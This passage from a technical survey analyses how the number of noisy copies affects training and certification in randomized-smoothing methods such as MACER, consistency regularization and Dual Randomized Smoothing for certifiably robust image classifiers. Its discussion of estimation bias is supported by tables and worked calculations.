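The logarithm doesn't change which image is the worst, so the attack can minimize the mean score instead, which allows an unbiased estimate of the gradient. By Stein's lemma, the gradient of the mean score equals the average of (noise vector/σ²) × (score on that noisy copy). This formula doesn't need the network's gradient, so it works even with hard votes. Because the noise is added to the image, the formula gives gradients with respect to the image but not the weights.

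This attack was quite weak, and Salman and colleagues suspect that its gradient estimate varies too much. A rough calculation supports them. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and the scores from the example, the random error in an estimate from 128 copies is typically about 3.3/σ long, while the true gradient can be at most 0.39/σ long. The estimated direction is therefore mostly noise. Reducing the error to the gradient's largest possible length would take about 9,300 copies.

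Tuning the noise level by gradient raises a similar problem. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose a separate σ for each image by gradient ascent on the estimated radius, usually with one noisy copy per step. To reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, they write the noise as σ times a standard normal vector, so the random part no longer depends on σ and the gradient can pass through the network.

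This reduces the scatter but not the bias. The algorithm in Alfarra and colleagues' paper also picks the leading class again at each step, using the same copies it uses for the radius. With one copy and the scores from the example, it computes a radius of 1.28σ for the correct class half the time and 0.52σ for the wrong class otherwise. The average is 0.90σ, while the exact radius is 0.25σ. When the algorithm picks the wrong class, the step tunes σ to favor that class. The final certificate uses 100,000 new copies, so this error affects the choice of σ but not the estimate of p_A.

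### Comparing noisy copies directly

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a term to the loss that rewards agreement between noisy copies, instead of estimating the radius during training. They do this because if f returns the same class on every noisy copy, p_A is one and the exact radius is infinite.

Let F_i be the list of class scores on noisy copy i, and F̄ the average of these lists over k copies. For each copy, the loss adds the cross-entropy between F_i and the correct label to λ times the cross-entropy between F_i and F̄. The method uses k = 2 by default, and λ is usually 10 or 20 when the second term is added to plain noise training. The loss doesn't contain Φ⁻¹, so it avoids the exploding slope and doesn't need a hinge. The label term is computed on each copy separately and then averaged, so it is an unbiased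 estimate of its own objective.

Jeong and Shin criticize methods that use the average soft score instead of the hard vote share, because these methods push the scores toward one even though a large hard-vote radius only requires the same class to win on every noisy copy. Consistent with this criticism, Jeong and Shin observe that MACER produces much larger raw outputs than their method.

The agreement term has two parts, which we can calculate for the scores 0.9 and 0.3:

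cross-entropy with F̄ = divergence from F̄ + entropy of F̄,
0.92 = 0.25 + 0.67.

The divergence is zero when all copies have the same scores. The entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when F̄ puts all the probability on one class. Jeong and Shin found that without the entropy term, a large λ often pushed the scores toward a uniform distribution, where the copies have the same scores but those scores give little information about the class.

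When k = 1, the divergence vanishes because a single copy always agrees with itself, but the copy's entropy remains. For a score of 0.9 this entropy is 0.33, so the term would still push the network toward confident predictions. The paper's statement that the whole term vanishes contradicts its own decomposition.

Small samples also make the copies look too consistent, because F̄ includes the copies it is compared with. If the scores vary only a little, the average divergence from k copies is about (k − 1)/k of its true value. In the example with k = 2, half of all pairs have a divergence of 0.25 and the other half have none, so the average is exactly half the true value. Doubling λ corrects this bias, because the divergence shrinks by about the same factor for every image. No single constant can correct the biases in MACER's radius term, because they differ from image to image. The entropy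 part is also too small on average (0.57 instead of 0.67 here), and its bias varies between images too.

Jeong and Shin also tested the squared difference between the scores of two copies, ‖F₁ − F₂‖². Its average is twice the total variance of the class scores, so two copies are enough for an unbiased estimate of the variance and its gradient. This is possible because the variance, unlike the radius, can be written as an average over pairs of copies.

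The agreement term does not depend on the label, so if the classifier assigns most copies of an image to the same wrong class, the term pushes its predictions for the rest toward that class. Only the label term counteracts this. MACER's filter avoids the problem by leaving such images out of the radius term, but it has to identify them from k noisy copies.

Both designs can shift the emphasis toward easy images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* measured the average length of the weight gradient for easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images (p_A below one half). At σ = 0.5, the average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times as long as for hard images with plain noise training, 0.78 times as long with consistency regularization, and equally long with SmoothAdv. The comparison does not include MACER, whose radius term would exclude every hard image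 if its filter used the exact scores.

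## What experiments show about the number of training samples

If the radius term in MACER suffers from estimation error, training with more noisy copies per image should give larger certified radii. Zhai and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies and found roughly that:

| k | Training time | ACR, σ = 0.25 | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.75 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 1.5 |
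|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | 0.448 | 77% | 27% | 0.306 | 36% | 5% |
| 2 | 8 h | 0.519 | 81% | 38% | 0.589 | 60% | 13% |
| 4 | 15 h | 0.517 | 79% | 38% | 0.665 | 60% | 18% |
| 8 | 31 h | 0.538 | 78% | 41% | 0.699 | 61% | 22% |
| 16 | 62 h | 0.556 | 81% | 43% | 0.712 | 60% | 23% |

Only the last training time was measured. The others are estimates based on time being proportional to k, which fits the paper's timings of 504 seconds per epoch with 16 copies and 31 seconds per epoch for plain noise training with one.

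At σ = 0.5, most of the gain comes from the second copy. Successive doublings of k add 0.076, 0.034 and 0.013, each about half as much as the one before. A bias that shrinks as 1/k would produce this pattern, but so would most other benefits of extra data. At σ = 0.25, the pattern is less regular, and going from two copies to four gives no gain.

### Is estimation error the cause?

A larger k also lets the network see more noisy versions of each image and uses more computation. One way to separate these effects is to see what extra copies do without the radius term. Zhai and colleagues report average certified radii for all four combinations:

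| | σ = 0.25, k = 1 | σ = 0.25, k = 16 | σ = 0.5, k = 1 | σ = 0.5, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the radius term | 0.416 | 0.488 | 0.491 | 0.515 |
| With the radius term | 0.448 | 0.556 | 0.306 | 0.712 |

At σ = 0.5, the 15 extra copies of each image add only 0.024 without the radius term but 0.406 with it, so the copies alone cannot explain much of the gain. At σ = 0.25, they may explain most of it, since they add 0.072 without the term and 0.108 with it. The comparison is not exact, because plain noise training ran for 150 epochs and MACER for 440, but the longer training should have made the gain without the radius term look larger.

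The accuracy curves support the same conclusion. At σ = 0.5 without the radius term, increasing the number of copies from one to 16 raised accuracy at radius zero from 65% to 69% but lowered it at radius 1.5 from 9% to 6%. With the radius term, increasing the number from two to 16 left accuracy at radius zero at 60% and raised it at radius 1.5 from 13% to 23%. This is consistent with the calculation for the hinge, which switches off the radius gradient too early when only a few copies are drawn and all happen to score well.

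With one copy (k = 1) at σ = 0.5, adding the radius term reduced the average radius. The network reached 0.306 in about four hours, while plain noise training reached 0.491 in 1.3 hours, so a lack of computation does not explain the gap. A likely cause is the correctness filter, which at k = 1 leaves misclassified copies with only the cross-entropy gradient. For two classes and the settings of this experiment, the loss gradient is over a hundred times as large for a barely correct copy as for a barely wrong one. With two or more copies, the radius term can also contribute a gradient for a misclassified copy, provided the average over the copies still favors the correct class.

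The weight of the radius term, λ, is another possible cause. Zhai and colleagues kept it at 12 for every k. The loss multiplies λ by the radius, which scales with σ, so the same λ counts twice as much at σ = 0.5 as at σ = 0.25. Even with 16 copies, λ = 4 did slightly better than λ = 12 at σ = 0.5, with an average radius of 0.726. For ImageNet, they used two copies and chose λ = 6 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 3 at σ = 0.5. A smaller λ might have prevented much of the damage at k = 1, but they reported no such run.

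The gains beyond four copies could plausibly come from the extra computation rather than the number of copies. Zhai and colleagues also trained with 16 copies for only 150 epochs, which took 21 hours. At σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.531, between the results for four and eight copies in the table, whose estimated training times are 15 and 31 hours. At σ = 0.5, it was 0.712, slightly above both, but this run used the better λ of 4. So for the same computation, 16 copies have at most a small advantage over training with four or eight copies for more epochs.

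Random variation between runs makes small differences hard to interpret. The paper reports no repeated runs, but its experiments with the hinge parameter γ suggest that single MACER runs may differ by several hundredths in average radius. At σ = 0.5, the average radius fell from 0.712 to 0.634 when γ rose from 12 to 14, then rose to 0.695 at γ = 16, a pattern that γ alone is unlikely to explain. Other methods can vary much less. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* reports a standard deviation of at most 0.0022 across three runs of its own method.

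A controlled test could draw 16 copies of each image in every run and change only how the radius term groups them, from 16 groups of one, to eight groups of two, up to one group of 16. The loss would average the radius terms of the groups. The runs would then differ in estimation error but use the same number of copies and nearly the same computation. Each grouping would need its own tuned λ and several random seeds.

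Such a test should also measure the estimation error by comparing the radii estimated in training with accurate radii for the same weights. With 1,000 training images and 10,000 noisy copies of each, one check would take about 25 minutes at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 certification. Without this measurement, the best reading of the MACER results is that estimation error probably explains the failure at k = 1 and σ = 0.5, and part of the gain as the number of copies increases from two.

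### Other training methods

Plain noise training is a useful comparison because its loss, unlike MACER's, is unbiased at any k. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* reports average radii of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for this method with four copies. The MACER paper reports 0.416, 0.491 and 0.458 with one copy. If the extra copies caused these gains of about 0.07, they must have done so through a less noisy gradient, more views or more computation.

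However, comparisons between papers are rough. MACER scores 0.726 at σ = 0.5 in its own paper but 0.680 in the later one. The later paper also lists two values for plain noise training at σ = 0.5 (0.562 in its main comparison and 0.525 in an ablation) without explaining the difference.

Consistency regularization with its default of two copies did about as well as MACER with 16. In the later paper's comparison, its average radii were 0.547, 0.716 and 0.757 at the three noise levels, against 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760 for MACER. This may be because tuning λ can offset part of the small-sample bias in consistency regularization's agreement term. The methods differ in other ways, but the result shows that good training does not require an accurate estimate of each radius.

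For SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked images, more copies did not reliably help. From hundreds of published CIFAR-10 models, Zhai and colleagues picked the one with the highest average certified radius at each noise level. The chosen model used eight copies at σ = 0.25 but only two at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. This is weak evidence because the models also differed in attack size, and the highest score among so many models is partly due to luck.

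The choice of network can affect certified accuracy more than the number of noisy copies does. Alfarra and colleagues trained MACER with 64 copies on an 18-layer network, and their best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 26.6%. MACER reached 38% with 16 copies on a 110-layer network.

### The cost of training and certification

Using extra copies in training takes about as much GPU time as certifying a whole test set. The table gives GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies per certified image in the first three rows and 10,000 in the last, which is for *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, a 2025 method that chooses a noise level for each input.

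| Method | Training | Certifying 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training, 1 copy | 1.3 | 42 |
| MACER, 16 copies | 62 | 42 |
| SmoothAdv, 8 copies and 10 attack steps | 83 | 42 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 19.5 | 63 |

The 42-hour figure is based on the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed, but they used different hardware from the training runs. The times in the last row are all for the same type of GPU, but the training time doesn't include pretraining the large networks that the method builds on.

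With plain noise training, certifying the test set takes over 30 times as long as training the network. With MACER, training takes longer than certifying the test set, even though training processes 352 million noisy copies and certification processes a billion. Each training copy needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and training and certification ran on different GPUs. Training happens once, but each new input takes the same time to certify, so total certification time exceeds MACER's training time after about 15,000 images.

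These ratios depend heavily on the network and the hardware. Alfarra and colleagues used a smaller network and certified a CIFAR-10 image from 100,000 copies in 1.6 seconds, a rate of 10,000 images in 4.4 hours. Training with MACER on ImageNet took 118 hours on four GPUs, or 472 GPU-hours, even with only two copies of each image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images at 110 seconds each would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, which helps explain why papers usually certify only 500 of them.

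### Choosing a noise level from a few copies

Some methods use rough radii to make a choice instead of putting them in a loss. When Alfarra and colleagues tune σ for each image by gradient ascent, they usually draw one noisy copy of the image per step but take hundreds of steps. The published code clips scores at 0.98, and a copy that reaches this limit raises σ by only about 0.0002. Because the final σ reflects hundreds of copies, a single unlucky one has little effect.

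A search without this averaging did much worse. Alfarra and colleagues tried a grid of noise levels between 0 and 1, with 200 evaluations per image. They used either 200 levels with one copy each, or fewer levels with two, four or ten copies each. More copies per level improved certified accuracy even though the grid became coarser, but every version did worse than using the same σ for all images.

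Selection bias can explain this. Suppose that above σ = 0.8, only one copy in ten gives class A a score of 0.98 or more. The one-copy search tests 40 levels in this range, so it has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one such copy. If the search clips scores at 0.98, that copy's estimated radius is above 1.64, larger than any level up to 0.8 can reach. The search then picks a noise level at which class A may lose most of the votes. With ten copies per level, one such copy is not enough to raise the estimated radius this far.

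Gradient ascent improved certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on all three kinds of CIFAR-10 models, without retraining them:

| Model | Copies per step | Fixed σ | σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 1 | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 46.7% | 52.1% |
| MACER | 8 | 43.6% | 52.3% |

MACER gained the most, but the underlying networks differ, so this does not show that eight copies per step are better than one. Also using the method during training raised the three results to 50.4%, 52.8% and 52.7%.

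Changing σ from image to image can also invalidate the certificate, because the radius theorem assumes the same noise level at every point within the radius. To address this, Alfarra and colleagues store earlier inputs and their certified regions, and adjust later predictions that conflict with them. The classifier's predictions can therefore depend on the order of the inputs, although no conflicts arose in their experiments.

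### Discarding and reweighting training images

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* uses rough estimates to decide which images to train on. The method starts with plain noise training. After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, it classifies 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image and permanently discards images with too few correct votes. The threshold is 50% at σ = 0.25 and 40% at the higher noise levels. This removes 9%, 20% and 42% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

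The correct label is known in advance, so sampling error does not bias its estimated vote share. The error mainly affects images near the threshold. With a threshold of 40%, an image whose true share is 50% has about a 2% chance of being dropped, and one whose true share is 30% has about a 2% chance of being kept. An image dropped by mistake never returns, but these mistakes probably matter little, since the average radius at σ = 0.5 stayed between 0.740 and 0.760 across the six thresholds tested.

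The timing of discarding matters about as much as the threshold. Discarding images after 70 epochs gave 0.760, while discarding them after 50 or 130 epochs gave 0.738. The paper explains that early discarding removes images that the network would still have learned. Increasing the number of noisy copies would not prevent this error, because it would only make the measurement of the current network more accurate.

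Reweighting has a stronger bias. It uses a lower bound computed from 16 copies of each image to set how often that image appears. The table compares the average weight from 16 copies with the weight that the exact radius would give.

| p_A | Weight from the exact radius | Average weight from 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| 0.99 | 3.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.999 | 4.58 | 1.63 |

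The small sample makes the weights much more equal than intended, mainly because 16 noisy copies cannot certify a large radius. The network is trained on the easiest images at most 1.64 times as often as the hardest, instead of four or five times as often. A larger sample would therefore change the training objective as well as reduce the random error. That random error matters less here than in discarding, because the method redraws the copies every ten epochs, so weights that are too high or too low by chance partly cancel out.

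Even these coarse signals had large effects on the average certified radius:

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.486 | 0.525 | 0.534 |
| Discarding only | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.665 |
| Reweighting only | 0.512 | 0.662 | 0.695 |
| Both | 0.523 | 0.672 | 0.736 |
| Both, with attacked noise | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

At σ = 0.5, discarding gains 0.065 instead of 0.102 when measured against the paper's other baseline of 0.562. These methods were designed to show that neglecting hard images can raise a network's average radius. At σ = 1, the full method lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 42.0%.

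The attacked noise in the last row addresses another weakness of small samples. If an image has p_A = 0.99, four copies with random noise include a misclassified one only 4% of the time, so the network learns little about that image from most training steps. The method changes the direction of each noise vector, but not its length, until the network misclassifies the copy or the allowed steps run out. These vectors are no longer a random sample of the noise, so the loss overstates, by design, how often the network errs. Too many steps reduce the average radius, which at σ = 0.5 peaked at 0.760 with six steps and fell to 0.732 with ten.

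### Labeling the best noise level from 100 copies

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, train a second network to choose a noise level for each input. On CIFAR-10 the choices are σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They smooth this second network too, so that its choice provably stays the same within some radius, and certify the smaller of that radius and the classifier's own. This avoids storing earlier inputs. Each certificate is allotted half of the total failure probability.

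To create training labels, they estimate each training image's certified radius at every noise level from 100 noisy copies. They treat the level with the largest estimated radius as the best one and drop images whose estimated radius is zero at every level. Both steps therefore depend on estimates with sampling error, and these estimates tend to be too low because they are based on a lower bound.

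The labels can lean toward high noise. Consider an image with p_A = 0.999 at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 at σ = 1. With α = 0.001, the typical radii are:

| Noise level | Exact radius | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| σ = 1 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 1.23 |

The lower noise level is clearly better, but with 100 noisy copies its certified radius cannot exceed 0.75. The higher level would give the larger certified radius in about 60% of draws. Averaging over many similar images would not correct this, because the same limit applies to all of them.

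Dropping images whose estimated radius is zero also removes some that could be certified with more samples. At α = 0.001, a positive radius requires at least 66 of 100 votes, but only about 51.6% of 10,000. If an image has p_A = 0.6 at its best noise level and less than one half at the others, its exact radius is positive, but its radius estimated from 100 noisy copies would be zero about 87% of the time. The second network would therefore get little training on hard but certifiable images.

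The small samples seem to do little harm in practice. Sun and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 labeling with 1,000 and 10,000 copies and found almost the same certified accuracy at all radii. One reason may be that they train on soft labels, which give each noise level a share that grows with its estimated radius. If the two levels in the example were the only ones, the lower level's share would be 57% with the exact radii and 50% with the 100-copy radii, so the label changes only slightly even when the wrong level wins. Label errors may also be hard to see in the final results, because the second network's own certified radius limits the result for some inputs whichever noise level it chooses.

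After fine-tuning the classifier, the method certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the input. A classifier with σ fixed at 0.25 certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1.0, where the new method certified over 20%.

Small samples save the most compute on ImageNet. Labeling its training images at two noise levels, with 100 copies each, took 128 GPUs about 42 hours. These 5,400 GPU-hours were about 90% of the method's total training compute. With 10,000 copies, labeling alone would have taken about 540,000 GPU-hours.
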